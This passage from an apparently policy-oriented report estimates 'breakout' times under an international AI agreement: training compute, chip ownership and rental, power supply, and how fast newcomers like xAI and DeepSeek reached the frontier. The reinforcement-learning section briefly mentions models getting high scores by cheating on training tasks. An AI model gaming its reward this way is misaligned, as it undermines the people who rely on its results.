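The frontier also advances over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a measure of OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. A breakout estimate therefore needs to specify the date of the frontier it refers to, because a model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December.

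### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run uses a small part of the computing power that goes into a model. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts because they listed on the stock market. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data, and for models that the companies never released.

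If a project needed research and final training in the same proportions, 500,000 H100s would take eight to twenty months to produce a 10²⁷ FLOP model, although the final run would take only 58 days. This estimate assumes that chip time is proportional to spending. Multiplying the FLOP by the same factor would be wrong because chips are idle more often during experiments, and Denain and Wu caution that research may account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

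Twenty months is probably too long for someone reproducing an existing model. Companies' research budgets also pay for other products and future models, and a follower can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their spending to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's high share also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on them. A saving from following another company is therefore plausible, but we can't estimate its size from these three companies.

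Dean's breakdown of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 is quite different, with 40% for training runs, 20% for generating data, 4% for research experiments and most of the rest for serving customers. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Dean counts attempts to train the next generation as training runs, whether or not they led to a release that year. Where the figures conflict for other reasons, Denain and Wu's deserve more weight because they start from reported spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its own computing power. If all the leading developers reported their allocations in the same categories, analysts would have to guess much less.

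A lack of money is unlikely to stop a leading company from attempting the final run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 690 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost between $1 billion and $2.1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so one to three weeks of that spending would cover the run.

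A training run can also finish on schedule and still produce a poor model. GPT-4.5 was a very large pre-training effort, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, its release in February 2025 was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

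An estimate should include some chance that the run fails. If a 58-day run has a one in four chance of failing, and the team notices only at the end and starts again, the expected time is 58 / 0.75, or 77 days. One time in sixteen, the first two attempts both fail and the project needs at least 174 days. A good team would notice most failures earlier by comparing the run with predictions from its experiments, which is another reason not to skip them.

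### Chips for running the model

Running many copies of a finished model places different demands on chips than training it does, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Analysts therefore consider the chips' memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from memory, as well as their arithmetic speed.

In Dean's scenario, the leading company in early 2027 runs 300,000 copies of a model with ten trillion weights. Each copy produces about 230 tokens (pieces of words) a second, many times faster than a person thinks. Running them all takes the memory bandwidth of 800,000 H100s. At that ratio, a project that trained such a model on 500,000 H100s could afterwards run about 190,000 copies on them, and one that trained it more slowly on 100,000 could run fewer than 40,000. These numbers are rough, because Dean assumes specialised chips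 that did not exist at the time of the forecast. Even so, a violator with a small cluster would take a long time to train the model and could then run far fewer copies of it.

Companies also have to run models for their customers while they develop new ones. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving its models. A company determined to break out could use its serving chips for training instead, but it would lose most of its revenue.

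### Stating the result as a range

A single number of days is misleading when the inputs are this uncertain. It is better to give each input a distribution, which specifies how likely its different values are, and calculate the distribution of the result. A computer usually does this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which it draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws.

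The training formula by itself can be worked out on a pocket calculator. The values below are again illustrative. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The inputs follow log-normal distributions, which means an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor.

| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 10²⁷ | 3.3×10²⁶ to 3×10²⁷ | 3 |
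| H100s | 500,000 | 360,000 to 700,000 | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20% to 45% | 1.5 |

The middle values give 77 days. Combining the three slowest values gives about 490 days, and combining the three fastest gives 12. But it would take an unlikely coincidence for all three inputs to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, the factor for the result is

**exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 3.4,**

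which makes the 90% range 23 to 260 days. The chance that the run takes more than 490 days is about 1 in 150.

Setting all three inputs to their extremes can mislead negotiators in either direction. If they insist on a detection system that works within 12 days, they may reject an adequate agreement because it can't meet a case that will almost never arise. A government reassured by the 490-day figure would be relying on all three inputs to go against the violator. The relevant figure for the timing test is the fast end of the combined range, 23 days, or whichever percentile matches the risk the parties will accept. The 23 days cover only the run, and a violator would also need time for any other tasks on its critical path.

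Over 80% of the uncertainty in this example, measured by variance on the logarithmic scale, comes from the target. If the agreement fixed the prohibited size at 10²⁷ FLOP, the range would shrink to between 46 and 131 days. Analysts could then estimate fairly precisely how long it would take to exceed the limit, but they would know no more than before about how long it takes to build a model with a particular dangerous capability.

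Other inputs may not be worth refining. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an estimate of Anthropic's chip stock in which raising the assumed share of the power supply used by Amazon's chips from 20% to 80% lowered the total by only 15%. Better information about that share would hardly have improved the estimate.

Using the middle value for every task causes a different error when a step has to wait for several chains of tasks. Suppose the data centre and the experiments each have an even chance, independently, of taking 6 or 12 months. Each takes 9 months on average, so a simple schedule has training start after 9 months. But training needs both, and there is a three in four chance that at least one takes 12 months, so the average start is after 10.5 months. A simulation of the whole critical path avoids this error because it finds the slowest chain in every draw.

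The inputs aren't always independent. A very good team might achieve high utilisation, need fewer FLOP for the same capability and finish its experiments sooner. The fast values then tend to occur together, which makes the 12-day case less unlikely. Denain and Wu allow for a similar problem by drawing one utilisation rate and one chip price for all the models in each round of the simulation, because they expect the models to share these conditions.

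A range can also be too narrow because the method behind it is wrong. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 in two ways. The estimate based on the company's power supply was 384,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000. The estimate based on its cloud computing spending was 506,000, which is above that range. The two methods nearly agreed for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million. An analyst with only the first method could not have noticed the problem with the 2024 estimate.

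Some uncertainties should be kept as separate scenarios instead of being included in the distribution. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It used three scenarios for investment and the growth of the industry, which gave 61, 235 and 528 models, and put the remaining uncertainty into a range around each. It also checked whether each scenario was physically possible. The middle and high scenarios at first implied an unreasonable demand for electricity, so the paper reduced the assumed investment.

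Breakout estimates should separate open projects from covert ones, and reproducing a model from advancing beyond it. If an open breakout would take three months and a covert one three years, an average of about a year and a half describes neither. The violator will choose between them after seeing how the inspections work, so an analyst can't treat the choice as random.

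## How much computing power could a state or firm command?

The chip count in the training formula is the number of chips an actor could put to work on one project, which is always smaller than the number it owns or has on its territory. Published estimates of ownership are fairly good, but estimates of what a single project could use are much weaker.

### Who has the chips

Around the end of 2025, the world had between 17 and 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

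These figures are well out of date. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, companies added about 33 million H100-equivalents this year and the stock is now around 50 million. This rough extrapolation ignores retired chips.

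Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites were running or under construction in July, only three of them in China. Liang puts the sites' combined capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That would imply a world total of 44 million in July, but the 12 million seems to include unfinished sites, so the percentage is hard to interpret.

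About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow. Epoch AI's ownership estimate from April put Chinese companies' share lower, at just over 5%, partly because it left out smuggled chips.

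That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Very little of it is in large, publicly known European clusters. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known clusters operating. Most of the remaining chips are presumably in Asia, Canada and the Gulf, or in sites too small to attract attention.

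### How analysts count chips

Most estimates start from sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue, and analysts divide it by the average price per chip to get the number sold. Nvidia also said several times in 2024 and 2025 that about half of its data-centre revenue came from its few largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them bought. Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or 21% of its data-centre revenue.

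Large customers get discounts, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the average, is

**(1 − hd) / (1 − d).**

If half the market gets a 10% discount, ignoring it would cause an error of only 6%. Epoch AI also checks the result against each company's total investment. For example, Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue was about 11% in 2024. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

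Customs records provide a separate check, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and export them from there. These records are better than sales figures for identifying a chip's destination country, but worse for identifying its owner.

Analysts can also estimate a site's computing power from its electricity supply. In 2024 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, added 197,000 of them and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Dividing a site's power supply by a figure like this gives an estimate of how many chips it has, as long as the chips are of the same type. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. At the ratio in OpenAI's Nvidia-based data centre in Abilene, Texas, 170 megawatts would support about 147,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who measured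 the power at Horinger and assumed Nvidia chips would therefore overestimate its computing power by about 80%.

For companies that rent, spending is another clue. Anthropic was spending on cloud computing at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, this pays for

**$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents.**

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. The evidence for the end of 2025 conflicts. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI relies mostly on the memo, with a wide margin of error because OpenAI wrote it for its own investors. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would partly explain why its spending was low relative to its capacity.

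Estimates for China are less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Negotiators would also find it easier to compare two American companies with each other than with China. Much of the error in the American estimates comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, which would move both companies' figures in the same direction. The ranking of the two companies may therefore be clear even when their ranges overlap, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

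### From owned chips to usable ones

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Company | Owned | Running | Used by its own frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 (4.3–5.9) | 3.4 (2.6–4.6) | 1.6 (1.0–2.6) |
| Meta | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) | 1.7 (1.3–2.3) | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | 0.78 (0.76–0.81) | none |
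| OpenAI | almost none | rented | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | almost none | rented | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |

Almost a third of Google's chips weren't running yet. Installing chips takes between six weeks and six months after a sale, and Google was buying so fast that recent purchases made up a large part of its stock. About half of the running chips worked for Google Cloud, mostly for outside customers and business users of Google's models. Some ran search, advertising and other products. Google DeepMind, the division that builds its frontier models, could use about 1.6 million, and some of those were answering users' questions.

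Adding xAI's 550,000 to the figures for these four developers gives about six million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world total. The other 70% were used to recommend videos or run other companies' software, or had not yet been installed.

The estimates also get less certain at each step. The top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom for Google's total and 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind. The length of a training run would be uncertain by the same factor, even if everything else were known exactly.

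A large run also needs many chips in one place. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened in Memphis, and 300,000 by June 2025. Today's largest, Colossus 2, must have about 1.2 million, since Horinger has 7% of its capacity. That is only two or three percent of the extrapolated world stock.

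Distance between sites matters because chips training one model have to keep combining their updates to it. For a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, they must exchange roughly two terabytes at every step. This would take 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and the chips would be mostly idle during that time. A connection a hundred times faster would cut this to under two seconds, but it requires laying or leasing the fibre. Developers can also let the sites exchange updates less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

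Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. A remote site can use its own copy of the model to attempt tasks and send back only the results, so small and distant sites are more useful for this stage than for pre-training.

Companies own most of the chips, which is a further problem for governments. Berg and Ho expect an American national project to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of commercial ones. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Berg and Ho discuss the law mainly as a way to get power equipment quickly. Using it to take over data centres that customers are already using would be much more aggressive, and companies might fight it in court.

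Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power would make the largest project four to five times bigger. More recent figures give a slightly higher ratio. The five big American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 70% of these were running, the running total was almost six times what OpenAI had.

China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian resources. This could help it pool chips within the country faster, but the law would not apply to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

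Chips held abroad are hard to assign to any one state or firm. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there, and warn that neither alone gives a government control. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the US government can order the company to shut it down. The host government can seize the building, but would then have to run the data centre without the owner's engineers or software updates. Adversaries who want to harm a rival may also target such sites, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

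### Switching from customers to training

Switching a chip from serving customers to training mostly means loading different software. DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that it moves chips to research and training at night, when fewer people use its models, so the switch can take only hours. This works only if the chips are already on a network fast enough for training. A company would have to rewire its smaller sites before training on them, or use them only for side jobs such as running reinforcement learning attempts.

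Some of the chips that run a developer's models are also outside its control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models from their own data centres, and the developer may be unable to redirect those chips. Whether analysts count them can change estimates of a developer's computing power by 10–25%.

Switching chips from serving customers to training saves more time on larger runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It used about 900,000 for research and development and most of the rest for customers. At 40% utilisation, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take 32 days on the research chips and 17 days on all the chips. Saving two weeks would hardly justify cutting off hundreds of millions of users, all of whom would notice the loss of service. For a run ten times as large, the switch would save five months.

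Serving chips therefore matter most for very large targets, or for companies with few research chips. They also matter for the experiments before the run, which a company can divide among many sites.

### Building more capacity

The two building times Finke cites, a record four months and a planned 12 months for a gigawatt site, are both exceptional. According to Berg and Ho, the four-month project was Colossus 1, and the industry would normally consider 16 months very impressive for such a project. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory and running gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

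Countries differ a lot in how fast they build data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that large projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and slowest in Germany. Delays often come from permits and queues for grid connections. Companies already have a strong reason to hurry, because a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million. But a government can waive its own permit rules, so commercial building times may overestimate how long a determined state would need.

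Once a data center has power, filling it with chips takes little time. CoreWeave told investors that it had installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips "within weeks" of getting access to finished facilities. A government could therefore build powered data centers, leave them empty, and buy the chips later. Anyone counting only its chips would then overestimate its breakout time by a year or more.

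Power becomes the main constraint for very large projects. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants then planned for that year. Their estimate looks much too low, because it implies about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,160 at Abilene in March 2026. Berg and Ho assume rapid gains in efficiency and scale the power down to match 40% utilisation, but a chip still draws a lot of power while waiting for data. At Abilene's ratio the project would need 31 gigawatts, and even with Nvidia's more efficient GB200 chips it would need about 22. Large power plants have historically taken around five years to build, so a national project would probably run short of electricity before it ran short of chips.

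Most countries would also have to import the chips. These countries depend on factories in Taiwan and on American companies, and either the Taiwanese or the US government could stop their orders.

China is the main exception because Huawei makes AI chips there, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of the 33 million H100-equivalents in the extrapolation above, Huawei would produce fewer than 800,000 this year. Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

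Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available in 2026. It expects this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could therefore fall to around 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply would raise that to only about 11%.

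A change in American export policy could matter more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would exceed China's stock at the end of 2025, which was around two million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. Nvidia had licences to export H200s but had not shipped any by January 2026.

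Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and badly documented. Developers can still train models on them, but probably at lower utilisation than the 40% assumed for a good Nvidia cluster.

### Renting

A company can reach the frontier with almost no chips of its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They rent chips through long contracts, and cloud companies built whole sites for them, but a new customer can't get that much capacity at short notice. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave in late 2025, and in early 2026 it was receiving at most a third of the capacity it had ordered.

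CoreWeave's accounts show that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue is proportional to chips, all its other customers shared about 270,000 of the 780,000 H100-equivalents it had running at the end of 2025. A newcomer would have to outbid those customers or wait for new sites. It could also rent smaller amounts from dozens of other cloud companies, but those chips would be scattered.

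Money is less of an obstacle. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, 100,000 H100s cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year, which many governments could afford.

Renting also lets Chinese companies use chips they can't legally import. US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but in early 2026 they still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's cloud customers. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out all offshore rentals, so they underestimate how much computing power Chinese developers can use in peacetime.

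The United States has been slow to regulate this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some of those training large AI models, but it did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration left office. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that offshore rental was legal, but that may have changed by December.

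Even without such rules, a cloud company knows how many chips a customer has, for how long, and who pays. It can also measure the chips' power use and network traffic, which look different for a large training run than for thousands of small jobs. It doesn't necessarily know what the customer is training, because customers can encrypt their data. It may not know who is using the chips either. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, so the owner of a chip may be two contracts away from its user.

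A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, but deciding to do so takes longer. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services seven weeks later, after an investigation. An AI developer could use such a delay to copy its model elsewhere. Copying a model with a trillion weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour.

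Whether rented chips should count towards latent capability depends on how much computation a customer could do before losing access to them. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a customer would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about seven hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for most of this year's Claude models, in a month. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take more than nine months, during which the cloud company and its government could notice it.

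Rented chips should count in full if the agreement prohibits even small training runs, or if the cloud company is under the authority of the violator's government. They should count for much less in a long training run on a rival's territory, because the rival can end it. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same chips twice. For example, the New Carlisle site appears under Amazon in a list of owners and under Anthropic in a list of users.

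### Three actors compared

The table compares a leading American firm, China, and a rich state with few chips. The chip numbers for Google and Horinger are published estimates, and the other two are assumptions. All times are calculated at 40% utilisation and cover only the training run.

| Actor and chips used | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with DeepMind's share | 1,580,000 | 2 | 18 |
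| China, with a quarter of its 2025 stock | 500,000 | 6 | 58 |
| China, with Horinger alone | 81,000 | 36 | 357 |
| Rich state, with a new or rented cluster | 100,000 | 29 | 289 |

Google could start almost at once. It designs its own chips and has its own data centres, so no cloud company could cut it off. The main external check on Google is the US government, which could order it to stop. If the government wanted the breakout, it could help Google get more power and chips. The 18-day estimate may be too short because it assumes that DeepMind's sites could work together efficiently on one run. But it is based on the computing total for the end of 2025, and Google has bought millions of H100-equivalents since.

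The time China would need depends mostly on how quickly it could pool its chips. It has about 25 times as many as Horinger, but they belong to many companies and include several incompatible types. Gathering half a million into a few well-connected sites could take longer than the 58-day run. At 20% utilisation, which may be more realistic for Huawei chips, Horinger alone would need over two months for 10²⁶ FLOP and almost two years for 10²⁷. China's shortage of large sites would matter much less under a low limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, because Horinger could exceed that in a day.

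The rich state's training run would be shorter than Horinger's, but the state would first have to get the chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $3–4 billion. If they arrived on time and the state matched the four-month building record, it could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 14 months. With a 16-month build, the state would need more than two years. Renting could save most of the construction time, but a foreign company could then cut the state off during the nine-month run. If the United States refused to license either the sale or the rental, the state would have to turn to smugglers or to Huawei, which can't make enough chips to meet China's own demand.

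## How much time do people and data add?

People and data add almost nothing to the breakout time of a company that already builds frontier models, because it has both at the start. A newcomer has to assemble them, and the best evidence on how long that takes is the record of companies and governments that have recently tried to reach the frontier.

### How long newcomers took

| Entrant | Start | Staff | Chips | Model | Months taken | Months behind the frontier |
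|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | about 900 | 200,000, mostly H100s | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 | 2–5 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | about 160 | 2,048 H800s for pre-training | R1, January 2025 | 18 | 1–4 |
| Meta's restart | June 2025 | unknown | about 1 million H100-equivalents | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 | unclear |
| Amazon | mid-2023 | unknown | unknown | Nova Pro, December 2024 | about 17 | at least 5 |
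| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | unknown | 4,096 A100s | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | about 40 | at least 6 |
| Switzerland | December 2023 | over 800 | 4,096 GH200s | Apertus, September 2025 | 21 | at least 29 |

The chip figures for xAI and Meta come from R&D World and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The staff figures are much less reliable. Those for xAI and DeepSeek come from an undated ranking in AI Spectrum India, while an investor's profile of xAI by Zou lists 4,610 employees in January 2026. Switzerland's figure counts everyone in a national research programme, most of whom did not work on the model.

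The distances for xAI and DeepSeek use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, but lower than o1, then one month old, so it was one to four months behind. The scores have a margin of error of about two points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so this margin adds almost two months of uncertainty either way. For Amazon and the two national programmes, the minimum distance is the age of an earlier leading model that they failed to match on published tests.

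Meta's position is harder to state in months. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 92.7% to 94.3% for three rivals, but beat all three on a health test.

So two organisations got within a few months of the frontier about a year and a half after they started. Their speed may not be typical, because failed entrants are easy to miss. Inflection AI, for example, started in 2022 with plenty of money and chips, but two years later Microsoft hired most of its staff. If ten teams try and two succeed in 18 months, someone who has heard only of the successes will think that 18 months is normal. This bias matters less for the timing test, which depends on the fast cases.

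The starting dates are also misleading. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100 chips by 2021. Meta already had thousands of engineers and one of the world's largest chip fleets, so it spent those ten months rebuilding an existing programme.

The moving frontier biases the figures the other way. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4. xAI passed GPT-4 with Grok-2 in August 2024, 13 months later, but the frontier had moved on by then, and xAI needed another six months to get close to it. If an agreement had frozen the frontier in July 2023, the relevant figure would have been 13 months.

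More companies have caught up since. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies with a model above 50 on its index rose from two to six in six weeks, with Meta, xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai joining. Some of this increase is due to the threshold, since companies just below it could all cross at about the same time. In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), a portfolio manager doubts that Meta and SpaceX have really caught up, and a Meta employee says the company still feels behind. OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger models they haven't released.

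### What experienced staff know

Published papers explain how frontier models work in general, but they leave out many of the decisions that determine whether a run succeeds. One of these is which experiments to trust. Suppose a team compares two training recipes at 10²² FLOP. Recipe A has a loss 0.50 above the lowest possible value, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of this excess. Recipe B starts at 0.55, but each tenfold increase removes 15%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, A's excess is 0.33 and B's is 0.29, so a team that compared the recipes' losses only at 10²² FLOP would pick the worse one for the larger run.

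The remedy is to train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how Meta did this after rebuilding its pre-training methods over nine months. Meta calculated that the new methods could match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

This gives a rough idea of how much know-how reduces the compute needed. The two models came out a year apart, and methods across the industry improve about threefold a year, so ordinary progress could explain a factor of three. The remaining factor of more than three would come from Meta catching up with what its rivals already knew. A team without that knowledge would need over six months for a training run that takes its rivals 58 days. But the comparison is Meta's own, and Kahn reports that the company had boosted Llama 4's test results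 with special versions of the model that it never released.

Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, yet the two scored about the same. It also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, which scored lower. Some of these compute estimates are speculative, and DeepSeek may have saved effort by training on the outputs of American models, so skill can't explain the whole difference.

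Experienced staff also keep large runs going. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers have to find the broken part, restart from a saved copy, and decide whether a sudden rise in the loss will correct itself or ruin the model. Newcomers can read about these problems, but they learn to make these decisions well by running large jobs.

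Reinforcement learning depends on good tasks, which are hard to design. In a common method, the model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same task. If it makes eight attempts at a task that it solves 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and it learns nothing. At a 50% success rate, the chance of eight identical results is under 1%. Designers therefore have to keep finding tasks of the right difficulty as the model improves, and check that it can't get a high score by cheating. Large-scale reinforcement learning is also "notoriously prone to instability", according to Meta.

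### How many people have this experience

There is no reliable count of people with close experience of large training runs. Company totals include sales and support staff, and Epoch AI warns that they aren't comparable, partly because companies outsource different kinds of work. If DeepSeek really had about 160 employees, a team of that size is enough to get near the frontier. If ten companies each have between 100 and 300 people with this experience, the world has between 1,000 and 3,000. This is a guess, but a true number as low as 50 or as high as 50,000 would be surprising.

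Skilled AI researchers and engineers are scarce enough to be very expensive. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new AI programme. Kahn reports that Meta also offered researchers at rival companies pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. These prices partly reflect bidding between rich companies, but Meta is unlikely to have paid them if it could have trained its own engineers to the same level in a few months.

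People move between companies easily. xAI's founders had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and similar places, and they brought much of the knowledge the company needed. Axios reports that in 2026 Google lost several leading researchers, including its chief scientist, and had setbacks with its Gemini models. FutureSearch forecasts how many senior people will leave the big companies for new ones. It lowers its estimate slightly to account for retention offers and garden leave, a paid period in which departing staff may not work for a competitor.

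Visas, family and security rules make it harder for people to move between countries, but China no longer depends on such moves. DeepSeek hired mainly young graduates of Chinese universities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese companies have "world-class" talent and plenty of data, and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic competes with those companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, according to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of only seven months between 2023 and late 2025. Such a small gap would be hard to explain if China lacked skilled people.

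### What happened with nuclear weapons

Historians of nuclear weapons have argued for decades about how much of this kind of knowledge can be written down. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995, and MacKenzie again in *Knowing Machines*, that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge. This is the skill and judgment that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. If they are right, a country with complete blueprints would still have to learn much of the work for itself.

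The United States designed its first nuclear bombs at Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, mostly because the practical engineering proved so difficult. In the late 1980s American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the country had only about fifty good designers, and that it could take ten years to train one. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook and given up.

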